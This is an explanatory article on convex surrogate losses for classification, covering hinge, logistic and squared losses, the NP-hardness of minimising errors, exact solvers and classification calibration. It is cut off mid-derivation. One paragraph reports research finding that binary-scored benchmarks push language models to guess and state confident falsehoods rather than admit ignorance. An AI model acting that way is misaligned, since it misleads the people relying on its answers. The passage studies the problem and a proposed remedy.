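# Convex surrogate losses and the nonconvex losses they stand in for

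## What is a convex surrogate loss, and what does it stand in for?

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. Most machine learning programs adjust a predictor to make its average loss over a set of examples as small as they can. The loss people care about is often hard to minimise directly. For example, the owner of a spam filter wants it to misfile as few messages as possible, but the number of misfiled messages gives an optimiser little information about how to improve the filter. The filter's designers therefore have the program minimise a different function, called a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise and which they hope will also reduce the number of misfiled messages. The classical surrogates are convex, which means roughly that their graphs are bowl-shaped, with no higher low points where a search for the lowest one could get stuck.

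*All Models of Learning have Flaws* (2007), a blog post by the machine learning researcher John Langford, tabulates the methods, merits and faults of fourteen approaches to learning. In the approach it calls "convex loss optimization", one chooses a loss that is related to the real-world loss and convex for some family of predictors, then finds the global optimum. Langford credits the approach with clean mathematics that takes at least some account of computation, and with needing relatively little human tinkering. The first flaw he lists is that people are tempted to forget that real-world losses are nonconvex, and "the mismatch is always dangerous". The second is that the models are limited, because optimisation is often difficult when the predictor is more than a single layer of weights applied to fixed inputs.

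The first complaint is partly about people who mistake the minimum of the surrogate for the goal, which is not a fault in the mathematics of minimising it. It was also a complaint about the leading approach of the day. A year earlier, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) had observed in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that convex methods had largely displaced nonconvex ones such as neural networks, a trend that has since reversed. Langford's table has a separate row for gradient descent, the method of tuning a model's parameters by small downhill steps. It lists "directly optimizing the quantity you want to predict" among the method's merits, and gives its faults as being finicky and overfitting.

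### A loss set by the problem or by the solver

Langford was already uneasy about surrogates in 2005, when he distinguished two views of what a loss is. In the first, the loss is part of the problem: whoever needs the predictions decides how bad each mistake is, and the learner must accept that. In the second, the loss is part of the solution, and the solver chooses it to make the optimisation tractable. Langford preferred the first view. He compared the second to searching for dropped keys where the light is good, and admitted that he did not fully understand it.

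Langford's example came from a contest that Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues (2006) described in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*. The organisers scored entries by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual outcome. One good entry gave the right answer a tiny probability on a single example. Log loss is unbounded, so the entry lost first place because of that one mistake. Langford thought this unfair, since real-world losses are often bounded.

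Langford's readers objected. One asked about people whose job is to transmit data. An efficient code gives an outcome of predicted probability $p$ a codeword of about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so an outcome with a predicted probability of one in 1,024 takes ten bits to send, and the length grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. For these people, log loss is the true loss, and it has no upper bound because codeword length has none. The same reader complained that weather forecasters' "0% chance of snow" seemed to mean about one in ten, and wanted zero to mean zero. Langford answered that he did not claim any particular loss was always inappropriate.

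Langford's *Loss Function Semantics* (2007) lists what a predictor ends up estimating under several losses. Squared loss leads to the mean of the outcome, absolute loss to the median, and log loss to the predictor that gives the shortest description of the data. A commenter objected that this was backwards, since a decision-maker starts from costs and derives everything else from them. Langford largely agreed, but added that people new to the field find it hard to specify their loss, and that losses with a known meaning help them. When Yann LeCun and Fu Jie Huang called log loss the only well-justified loss, Langford replied in his notes on their paper, *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models*, that others, including squared error, could be well justified too.

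Whether a loss is a surrogate therefore depends on what its user wants to minimize. The same formula can be the true loss for a firm that compresses data and a surrogate for a firm that filters spam.

### Score, margin, risk and convexity

The theory is simplest when there are two possible labels. Each example has features $x$, a list of measurements, and a label $y$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. The model computes a real number $f(x)$, the score, and predicts $+1$ when the score is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. The margin is the product

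$$m = y\,f(x),$$

which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Its size shows how emphatic the model was. A linear predictor, or halfspace, computes its score as a weighted sum of the features, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, and training changes only the weights $w$. The second name comes from geometry: the points with score zero form a flat boundary that cuts the space of features in two.

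The true loss of plain classification is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In terms of the margin, it is 1 when $m \le 0$ and 0 otherwise. (A score of exactly zero is a tie. Bartlett and colleagues count it as an error and Francis Bach's lecture notes *Learning theory from first principles* (2020) do not, but the choice makes very little difference.) The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over the whole distribution of examples, which for the 0-1 loss is the probability of an error. The lowest risk any predictor can achieve is usually above zero. If 70% of patients with a certain set of symptoms have a disease, a predictor that uses only the symptoms will be wrong about at least 30% of those patients. Excess risk is the difference between a predictor's risk and the lowest achievable risk, so a predictor that is wrong about 34% of these patients has an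 excess risk of four percentage points on them.

Each surrogate $\varphi$ has a surrogate risk, the expected value of $\varphi(y f(x))$. A learner has only a finite sample, so it cannot compute this risk or the 0-1 risk, and it minimises the sample average of the surrogate loss instead. Bartlett and colleagues point out that a trained classifier can therefore fall short in three ways: the sample was too small, the model class did not contain a good enough predictor, or minimising the surrogate produced a predictor that minimising the 0-1 loss would not have.

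A function $g$ is convex if, for any two points $u$ and $v$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$g(tu + (1-t)v) \;\le\; t\,g(u) + (1-t)\,g(v).$$

The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line segment joining two of its points. The 0-1 loss is not convex. Its values at margins $-3$ and $1$ are 1 and 0, so the line joining those points has height one half at the midpoint, $-1$, but the loss there is 1. The 0-1 loss also jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else. According to *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), the usual reasons for replacing a true loss are that it is computationally hard to minimise or that it lacks the smoothness optimisation algorithms depend on. Both reasons apply to the 0-1 loss.

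Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so a procedure that can no longer improve by small steps has reached a global minimum. The learner searches over weights rather than margins, so the average loss has to be convex as a function of the weights. With a linear predictor, any loss that is convex in the margin meets this requirement, because the margin $y\,(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)$ is linear in the weights, a convex function of a linear function is convex, and an average of convex functions is convex. *Properties of Loss Functions*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, splits the requirement into a convex loss and a model that preserves the convexity, and remarks that the loss is usually convex while the model is often the problem. Langford's second flaw is the same observation.

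### The common surrogates

Four surrogates account for most of the classical methods. In the table below, $m$ is the margin and logarithms are natural.

| Loss | Formula | At $m=-1$ | At $m=0$ | At $m=2$ | Method that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if $m \le 0$, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (the true loss) |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | support vector machine |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.127 | logistic regression |
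| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | 2.718 | 1 | 0.135 | AdaBoost |
| Squared | $(1-m)^2$ | 4 | 1 | 1 | least squares |

The hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, so increasing the margin further doesn't lower it. The logistic and exponential losses never reach zero, so a learner can always lower them a little by increasing the margin on an example it already classifies correctly. On misclassified examples, the exponential loss grows much faster than the logistic loss. At a margin of $-5$, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148, so a few badly misclassified examples can dominate the average exponential loss.

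Squared loss is unusual because it penalises a margin of 2, a confident right answer, as much as a margin of 0, which favours neither class. This happens because $(1-m)^2$ equals $(y - f(x))^2$ when $y$ is $\pm1$, so the method fits the labels as if they were ordinary numbers and, as Bach remarks, ignores the fact that they can take only two values. Langford nonetheless uses squared loss as his standard illustration. His post *Optimal Proxy Loss for Classification* defines a proxy loss, his name for a surrogate, as one that is much easier to optimise than the loss the world imposes, and its example is a linear predictor fitted by squared loss and then used to make yes-or-no decisions.

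The logistic loss is log loss, also called cross-entropy, in another notation. If the model turns its score into a probability by the formula $P(y=1 \mid x) = 1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, then the model's probability for the label that occurred is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and minus its logarithm is $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

The hinge, exponential and squared losses lie on or above the 0-1 loss at every margin, as does the logistic loss when divided by $\log 2$. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) mentions such upper bounds when it describes surrogates as tractable convex substitutes. Textbooks often give them as the reason surrogates work, on the argument that lowering the surrogate loss must lower the 0-1 loss too. Bach calls this misleading as a sole justification, except where some predictor can bring the loss to zero. For example, an average hinge loss of 0.9 guarantees only that the error rate is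 at most 90%.

A surrogate need not be convex. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) replaces the logistic loss in an estimator with each of five other losses, including the hinge, squared and exponential losses and the nonconvex Savage loss, $(1+e^{m})^{-2}$. All five performed about as well as the logistic loss. This is only one estimation problem, and the choice of loss matters more elsewhere, but it shows that different surrogates can give similar results.

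### Two models, two rankings

An example shows how a surrogate and the true loss can disagree. Two models predict the labels of the same ten cases. Model A gives the right label a probability of 0.51 every time. Model B gives it 0.99 on nine cases and 0.4 on the tenth.

Each model predicts whichever label it thinks more likely, so model A makes no errors and model B makes one. Under the 0-1 loss, A wins. The mean log loss of A is $-\log 0.51 = 0.673$. For B it is

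$$\frac{9\,(-\log 0.99) + (-\log 0.4)}{10} = \frac{0.090 + 0.916}{10} = 0.101,$$

less than a sixth as much. A learner that had to choose between the two by log loss would take the model that makes more mistakes.

If these ten cases are typical of future ones and the user sees only the labels, A is the better model and log loss ranks the two incorrectly. B may be better if the probabilities can be trusted. In that case, we should expect about five errors from A in its next ten cases of this kind and about half an error from B, so A's error-free record looks like luck.

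Confidence alone can reverse the ranking again, as happened to the unlucky contestant. Suppose B had given the right label on the tenth case a probability of one in a million instead of 0.4. It would still make exactly one error, but its mean log loss would rise from 0.101 to 1.39, twice A's.

The surrogates also rank the two models differently from one another. Converting the original probabilities into scores with the logistic formula gives model A a margin of 0.04 on every case, and model B margins of 4.6 on nine cases and $-0.41$ on the tenth. The mean hinge loss is then 0.96 for A and 0.14 for B, and exponential loss gives nearly the same values. Mean squared loss is 0.92 for A and 11.8 for B, so it favours the model with fewer errors, but only because it penalises B heavily for nine confident right answers.

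### When the true loss is itself in doubt

All of this assumes that somebody knows the true loss. Langford thought it best to judge a predictor by the loss it incurs in the real world, but he listed the situations he had met in which that isn't feasible. Sometimes the prediction feeds into a complicated process that gives no feedback on the loss from a given error. Sometimes another system takes the prediction as input and needs it to have a definite meaning, such as a probability, so the people who build the predictor have to preserve that meaning without seeing the final use. And sometimes nobody knows the right loss and could find it only by experiment.

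In such cases people have to choose a measure of performance, which Langford calls a metric to distinguish it from both the world's loss and whatever the learner minimises. He advises putting closeness to the real problem above everything else. After that he wants the metric to be bounded, for a reason that applies beyond the contest. With an unbounded loss there may be no test set large enough to settle which of two systems is better, because one can construct cases in which the typical ranking flips each time the test set doubles. For a similar reason, he is wary of metrics that apply a formula to the whole test set at once. One example is the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one), which becomes very unstable when nearly all the test labels are the same.

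A good metric should also have a large gap between the loss of a trivial predictor and that of a perfect one. When two labels are equally common, always guessing the same label gives a 0-1 loss of 0.5, while always predicting a probability of one half gives a squared loss of 0.25, so the gap is twice as large under 0-1 loss. Langford also asks for a metric that has a clear meaning and is simple to implement. These criteria conflict. For someone who needs probabilities, he suggests squared loss over log loss because both have the right meaning but only squared loss is bounded.

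Things can thus go wrong in two ways. The surrogate may not match the true loss, which is the subject here, or the true loss as written may not match what people want. Neither better optimisation nor a better surrogate can fix the second problem.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero, so a model should always guess. A learner that maximised this score perfectly, without using a surrogate, would still produce confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to do this in training,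 with an explicit reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in the larger models.

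## Why not minimise the number of errors directly?

A computer can evaluate the 0-1 loss on a set of examples by counting mistakes, but finding weights that make this count small is hard.

### Six points and one weight

Suppose six examples have a single feature $x$, and the predictor's score is $f(x) = x - w$, so it predicts $+1$ for every $x$ above $w$. Training changes only $w$. The examples at $x = 1, 3, 4$ have the label $-1$, and those at $x = 2, 6, 7$ have the label $+1$. No value of $w$ gets all six right, because the positive example at 2 is below the negative examples at 3 and 4.

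| $w$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total hinge loss | 9.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

The error count changes only when $w$ passes an example. Between 1 and 2 it stays at two, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move from $w = 1.5$. Trying nearby values doesn't help either, because a step of one in either direction raises the count to three, although any $w$ between 4 and 6 would bring it down to one. He and Little (2023) note in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* that, in general, the gradient of the error count is zero wherever it exists, and the count can have a very large number of local minima.

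The hinge loss has a slope of $-2$ at $w = 1.5$, so descent increases $w$. The total loss keeps falling until $w$ reaches 4 and is lowest from 4 to 5, where the predictor makes only one error. Minimising the hinge loss is not guaranteed to work this well on other data.

With one feature, nobody needs a gradient, because a program can try all seven intervals. More features make this much harder. A formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of ways in which halfspaces can label $N$ points with $D$ features, provided the points are in general position (no three on a line, and so on):

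$$2\sum_{d=0}^{D}\binom{N-1}{d}.$$

This number is 12 for the six points above, including predictors with the two classes swapped. For a thousand points with ten features, it is about $5\times10^{23}$.

### Hardness for learners that output a halfspace

In the important case where some halfspace classifies every example correctly, linear programming can find one without trying all the possibilities. It does so in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

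Finding the halfspace that makes the fewest errors is NP-hard when no halfspace is error-free, a result that *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) credits to Johnson and Preparata in 1978. A polynomial-time method for this problem would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

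Finding a halfspace that is merely good is also NP-hard, as Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues proved in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (2006). For any $\varepsilon > 0$, even if some halfspace classifies a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that classifies a fraction $\frac12+\varepsilon$ correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this means that when some halfspace is right on 99% of the examples, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find one that is right on 51%, unless P = NP. The result can't be made much stronger, since one can always get half the examples right by drawing any boundary and choosing the better way to label its two sides. Guruswami and Raghavendra independently proved the same result, even for data whose features are all 0 or 1.

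Feldman and colleagues first show that when some solution satisfies nearly all the equations in a linear system, it can be hard to find one that satisfies even a small fraction of them. They then turn the equations into labelled points. One can replace an equation $a\cdot x = b$ by two inequalities, $a\cdot x > b-\delta$ and $a\cdot x < b+\delta$, and treat each as an example. An $x$ that solves the equation gets both examples right, and one that misses by more than $\delta$ gets exactly one right. The one half in their result comes from this, which is also why they need systems in which most equations fail by a wide margin.

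According to *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010), the task remains NP-hard even when a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples fit a monomial, a simple rule that only checks whether certain yes-or-no features all hold. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* extends the hardness result to learners that may output the sign of a polynomial of any constant degree.

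### Hardness for learners that may output anything

These theorems don't rule out that a learner allowed to output any program could match the accuracy of the best halfspace without finding a halfspace. Daniely (2015) points out in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* that nobody has an NP-hardness result for such learners, and that their freedom to output any program is the main obstacle to proving one. The known hardness results for these learners rely on other assumptions.

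Daniely's assumption concerns random K-XOR formulas. A K-XOR formula is a list of constraints on $n$ binary variables, each fixing the parity of $K$ of them. In a random formula, no assignment satisfies many more than half the constraints. The assumption is that for some constants $c > 0$ and $\eta < \frac12$, and for every $K$, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random formula with $n^{c\sqrt{K}\log K}$ constraints from one in which some assignment satisfies a fraction $1-\eta$ of the constraints. Gaussian elimination finds an assignment that satisfies every constraint if one exists. When even a small constant fraction must be violated, the best algorithms Daniely knew of needed on the order of $n^{K/2}$ constraints.

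Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error rate of $\frac12 - n^{-c}$ for any $c > 0$, even if the best halfspace's error rate is at most an arbitrarily small positive constant. If labels are assigned by fair coin flips, no predictor can beat chance on new examples. A learner that reliably beat chance whenever a good halfspace existed could therefore be used to distinguish structured data from random data, and thus structured formulas from random ones.

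Daniely supports the assumption with proofs that several large families of algorithms fail on the problem. Such assumptions can still turn out to be false. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz based earlier hardness results on a more speculative assumption, which other researchers refuted about a year later.

*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from an assumption common in cryptography. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some given vectors. The paper assumes that it is hard to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector, or to find a full set of short linearly independent ones, even to within a polynomial factor. These problems need only be hard for some lattices, whereas Daniely's must be hard for typical random formulas.

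If either lattice problem is hard, no polynomial-time learner can beat chance by even $1/\mathrm{poly}(M)$, where $M$ is the number of features. This holds even when the best halfspace has error as low as $\exp(-\log^{1-c} M)$ for a constant $c$ between 0 and 1, which tends to zero as $M$ grows. The hardness result can't extend to much lower error rates, because efficient learning is possible once the best error rate is on the order of $(\log M)/M$, about 0.7% for a thousand features.

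### Typical data may be easier

A worst-case result means every efficient algorithm fails on some data. The proofs use data that encode equations, parity formulas and lattices, and nobody has shown that medical records or emails resemble such data.

The difficulty of minimising the number of errors depends heavily on how the labels become wrong. In the hard cases, an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. If each label instead flips at random with the same probability, below one half, a variant of the perceptron algorithm can learn the halfspace in polynomial time. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) lists other favourable cases, such as when the data come from certain bell-shaped distributions and an adversary can corrupt only a small fraction of the labels.

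Restrictions on the features help even when the labels are arbitrary. For data spread uniformly over a sphere or over the corners of a cube, Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, gave an algorithm that provably comes within any constant $\varepsilon$ of the best halfspace's error rate in polynomial time. It fits a low-degree polynomial, a richer model than a halfspace, by minimising the absolute error on the labels, which is a convex surrogate for the number of errors. It then classifies by the polynomial's sign.

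For features with a Gaussian distribution, the running time is $M^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is polynomial only for a fixed $\varepsilon$. Even getting within ten percentage points of the best halfspace's error rate takes an exponent on the order of 100. Tiegel shows that, under the same lattice assumption, no algorithm can do much better.

The hardness results also limit what surrogates can do. A program can minimise the hinge loss in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, there must be data sets on which some halfspace classifies 99% of the points correctly but the one that minimises the hinge loss classifies less than 51% correctly.

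### What convexity buys

*Bowls and Learning* (Long, 2010) compares minimising a convex loss to letting a marble roll to the bottom of a bowl. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum. A program can also bound how far it still is from the minimum, and we can say in advance how many steps will be enough.

Let $F(w)$ be the average surrogate loss at weights $w$, let $g$ be its gradient there, and let $w^*$ be the best weights. The graph of a convex function never falls below its tangents, so $F(w^*) \ge F(w) + g\cdot(w^*-w)$. Rearranging gives

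$$F(w) - F(w^*) \;\le\; g\cdot(w-w^*) \;\le\; \|g\|\,\|w-w^*\|.$$

If the gradient of a convex surrogate loss has length 0.001 and the best weights are within a distance of 10 of the current ones, the loss is within 0.01 of its minimum. The gradient of the error count gives no such bound, because it is zero at both good and bad weights.

The same inequality gives the rate. Gradient descent repeats the step $w_{t+1} = w_t - s\,g_t$, where $s$ is the step size. (At a corner, as in the hinge loss, the slope of any line that touches the graph from below will do for $g_t$.) Suppose that the starting point is within a distance $R$ of $w^*$ and that no gradient is longer than $G$. Expanding the square of the new distance gives

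$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 = \|w_t-w^*\|^2 - 2s\,g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*) + s^2\|g_t\|^2$$
$$\le\; \|w_t-w^*\|^2 - 2s\,\big(F(w_t)-F(w^*)\big) + s^2G^2.$$

If we add up these inequalities over $T$ steps, the intermediate distances cancel. The last distance can't be negative and the first is at most $R$, so

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(F(w_t)-F(w^*)\big) \;\le\; \frac{R^2}{2sT} + \frac{sG^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest when $s = R/(G\sqrt T)$, where it equals $RG/\sqrt T$. Because the loss is convex, its value at the average of the $T$ weight vectors is no higher than the average of their losses, so the loss at the averaged weights is within $RG/\sqrt T$ of the minimum.

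With $R = 10$, $G = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the step size is 0.1 and the gap is at most $10/100 = 0.1$. For the hinge and logistic losses, $G = 1$ holds if the feature vectors have length at most 1. Shrinking the gap to 0.01 could take a million steps, so the guaranteed convergence is slow, but the number of steps doesn't depend directly on the number of features or examples. The guarantee applies to the surrogate loss, not the error rate.

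### How far exact minimisation has come

People do minimise the error count exactly when the problem is small enough. The usual tool is integer programming. Each example gets a variable $z_i$ that must be 0 or 1, and the program minimises the sum of the $z_i$, plus a penalty on large weights, subject to

$$y_i\,f(x_i) \;\ge\; 1 - M z_i,$$

where $M$ is now a very large number. Setting $z_i = 1$ excuses an example from the constraint at a cost of one error. (This version also counts an example as an error if it is on the right side with a margin below 1.) A branch-and-bound solver splits the problem into cases and discards a case when a lower bound shows that it can't beat the best solution so far. To get its bounds, the solver lets the $z_i$ take fractional values.

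Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* why this approach works badly. If fractions are allowed, setting all the weights to zero and every $z_i$ to $1/M$ satisfies the constraints and makes the objective almost zero, so the bounds are close to zero and rule out very little. They also show that, for large $M$, the problem with fractions is the support vector machine with hinge loss, so the hinge loss can be seen as a count of errors that allows fractional errors.

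In 2011 the operations researcher J. Paul Brooks solved 39% of 1,425 such problems within ten minutes each. Choi and colleagues repeated the exercise on a laptop with Gurobi 12, a leading commercial solver, and found little improvement. With 100 points, ten features and moderately overlapping classes, Gurobi solved nearly every problem for which it found any solution. With 50 features it solved none of the 90 problems, and with 200 or more points it never finished.

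They also tested how much minimising the number of errors directly improves accuracy, with a limit of three minutes per run. On 100 clean training points from two well-separated classes, the hinge loss led to an error rate of 1.0% on new data and the 0-1 loss to 1.1%. When about a tenth of the training points formed a distant cluster with the wrong label, the error rates were 9.2% for the hinge loss and 1.2% for the 0-1 loss. A tighter convex relaxation that they developed reached 2.4% with the contaminated data, using a small fraction of the computation, so solving a convex problem gave much of the benefit of counting errors.

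The method of He and Little uses geometry instead of a solver. One can always shift and tilt a best boundary until it passes through $D$ of the points without making it worse, and a small nudge then puts those $D$ points on their correct sides. So it is enough to try the boundary through every choice of $D$ points, which takes time on the order of $N^{D+1}$. He and Little found exact solutions for data sets of 975 points with three features, 89 points with six, and 502 points with four, the last of which has the most candidate boundaries, about 2.6 billion. For 150 points with three features, they put the worst-case running time at 1.2 seconds, compared with roughly 317 years for an earlier branch-and-bound method.

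The improvement over surrogates was modest. On the 975 points, the best halfspace made 54 errors and the support vector machine made 58. On the 89 points, they made 4 and 8. In cross-validation on six small data sets, the exact solution beat the support vector machine on unseen data in five, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points, and was 2.2 points worse on the sixth. Exact minimisation did not lead to disastrous overfitting, but some of these data sets are too small for such differences to mean much.

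In *Deep-ICE*, He, Miao and Little (2025) extended the method to very small two-layer neural networks. On 704 points with two features, they searched about 122 billion configurations within minutes on a graphics card and found a network that makes 16 errors. Training the same architecture by gradient descent on a surrogate loss gave 25 errors, more than the 19 made by the best halfspace. The running time grows as $N^{DK+1}$ for $K$ hidden units, and they consider exact solutions for deeper networks infeasible in practice.

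Minimising errors directly is easier for decision trees, which classify by a short series of yes-or-no questions, than for halfspaces. Once the first question has split the examples into two groups, a program can find the best subtree for each group separately and add up the errors. A halfspace doesn't allow this, because all the examples share the same weights. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) speed up this kind of search by up to 121 times by merging examples that are identical on the features under consideration. The resulting tree is provably the best for those features. When their program also chooses which features to consider, it can handle deeper trees but no longer guarantees the best one overall. In *Generalized Optimal Classification Trees*, Tu, Fan and Wu (2026) tested their integer-programming method for finding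 optimal trees on 50 benchmark data sets.

Larger problems usually require giving up the guarantee of a global optimum. In *Solving Constrained Affine Heaviside Composite Optimization Problems by a Progressive IP Approach*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the step functions but solve a sequence of smaller integer programs, which converges to a local optimum. On large classification problems with constraints on precision, their method found good solutions where a global solver ran out of time without finding any solution that satisfied the constraints.

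## When does minimising the surrogate also minimise the errors?

When support vector machines and boosting became popular, most people regarded their convex losses as a computational shortcut. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, studied how close minimising such a loss comes to achieving the lowest possible error rate. Bartlett and colleagues then found the exact condition under which it achieves that rate. Both analyses concern an idealised learner with unlimited data that can choose any function as its predictor. Such a learner can set the score at each input separately, so it is enough to study one input at a time.

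### Calibration at a single input

Suppose the label at some input is $+1$ with probability $\eta$, and the predictor gives the input a score $a$. The margin is $a$ if the label turns out to be $+1$ and $-a$ if it is $-1$, so the expected surrogate loss at this input is

$$C_\eta(a) = \eta\,\varphi(a) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-a).$$

For the patients of whom 70% have the disease, $\eta = 0.7$ and the better prediction is $+1$. The expected squared loss of a score $a$ is $C_\eta(a) = 0.7(1-a)^2 + 0.3(1+a)^2 = 1 - 0.8a + a^2$, which has its minimum of 0.84 at $a = 0.4$. Any score of zero or below has an expected loss of at least 1, which is at least 0.16 above the minimum, so minimising squared loss gives these patients a positive score.

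Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest value of $C_\eta(a)$ over all scores, and let $H^-(\eta)$ be the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. Bartlett and colleagues call a surrogate classification-calibrated if

$$H^-(\eta) > H(\eta) \quad\text{for every } \eta \ne \tfrac12.$$

(At $\eta = \frac12$ both predictions are equally good, so the definition imposes no condition.) The inequality has to be strict because otherwise a learner could use scores with the wrong sign to bring its surrogate risk arbitrarily close to the minimum, while still predicting the less likely label.

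### A test for convex losses

A convex loss $\varphi$ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at margin zero and $\varphi'(0) < 0$.

To see that this is enough, take $\eta > \frac12$. The slope of $C_\eta$ at zero is $(2\eta-1)\,\varphi'(0)$, which is negative, so $C_\eta$ is lower at some positive score than at zero. Since $C_\eta$ is convex, it never falls below its tangent at zero, and that tangent is above $C_\eta(0)$ at every negative score. The minimum of $C_\eta$ over the wrong scores, those at or below zero, is therefore $C_\eta(0) = \varphi(0)$. The case $\eta < \frac12$ is symmetric.

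If the slope exists but is zero or positive, then by the same tangent argument no positive score gives a lower $C_\eta$ than a score of zero when $\eta > \frac12$, so calibration fails. Calibration also fails if $\varphi$ has a corner at zero. Suppose $\varphi$ falls at rate $s$ just to the left of zero and at a slower rate $r$ just to the right. Raising the score slightly above zero lowers the first term of $C_\eta$ at rate $\eta r$ and raises the second at rate $(1-\eta)s$. When $\eta$ is only a little above one half, the increase is larger than the decrease, so a positive score is no better than zero.

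Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals $e^{-2m}$ for $m \le 0$ and $e^{-m}$ for $m > 0$, so that $s = 2$ and $r = 1$. For every $\eta$ between one third and two thirds, the best score is zero, which does not indicate which label is more likely. Yet this loss is strictly convex, always decreasing, and at least as large as the 0-1 loss at every margin. So, as Bach warns, being an upper bound is not enough to justify a surrogate.

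The hinge loss passes the test because its corner is at margin 1. Moving the corner to zero would give $\max(0,-m)$, which a learner can minimise by giving every input a score of zero. Squared loss also passes, although it penalises confident right answers, because its best score is $2\eta - 1$, which always lies between $-1$ and $1$.

A calibrated loss need not be convex. The S-shaped loss $1-\tanh(m)$ is also calibrated.

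### From surrogate risk to error rate

Calibration guarantees the right answer only at the minimum, which no real learner reaches exactly. To find out what happens near the minimum, we can compare what a wrong sign costs under the two losses. At an input with $\eta > \frac12$, predicting $-1$ instead of $+1$ raises the probability of an error from $1-\eta$ to $\eta$, an increase of $\theta = |2\eta - 1|$. It raises the expected surrogate loss by at least $H^-(\eta) - H(\eta)$. For a convex calibrated loss, $H^-(\eta)$ is $\varphi(0)$, so the least surrogate cost of an excess error $\theta$ is

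$$\psi(\theta) = \varphi(0) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

Bartlett and colleagues call this function the $\psi$-transform of the loss. (For a nonconvex loss, they take $H^- - H$ as a function of $\theta$, and $\psi$ is the largest convex function that lies nowhere above it.)

Now let $R(f)$ be the error rate of a predictor $f$ over all inputs, $R_\varphi(f)$ its surrogate risk, and $R^*$ and $R_\varphi^*$ the lowest values that any function can reach. Then

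$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \;\le\; R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*.$$

The proof starts with the excess error $R(f)-R^*$, which is the average, over all inputs, of a quantity that equals $\theta$ where $f$ has the wrong sign and zero elsewhere. Since $\psi$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that $\psi(R(f)-R^*)$ is at most the average of $\psi$ applied to that quantity. Only inputs where $f$ has the wrong sign contribute to this average, because $\psi(0)=0$. At each of those inputs, $\psi(\theta)$ is at most the extra surrogate loss that $f$ incurs.

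Improving this bound requires assumptions about the data. For every $\theta$ between 0 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution and a predictor whose excess error is exactly $\theta$ and whose excess surrogate risk is arbitrarily close to $\psi(\theta)$. With a convex loss, a single input is enough if its label is $+1$ with probability $(1+\theta)/2$ and its score is at or just below zero. On other data, the excess error can be much smaller than the bound allows.

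Calibration is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, on every distribution, predictors whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum also have error rates that approach the lowest possible.

### What an excess risk of 0.01 guarantees

For the hinge loss, $C_\eta(a) = 1 - (2\eta-1)a$ when $a$ is between $-1$ and $1$, and going outside that range never lowers the minimum. The minimum is therefore $1-\theta$, reached at $a = 1$ or $a = -1$. Subtracting this from $\varphi(0) = 1$ gives $\psi(\theta) = \theta$.

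For squared loss, $C_\eta(a) = 1 - 2(2\eta-1)a + a^2$. The minimum is at $a = 2\eta - 1$ and equals $1-\theta^2$, so $\psi(\theta) = \theta^2$.

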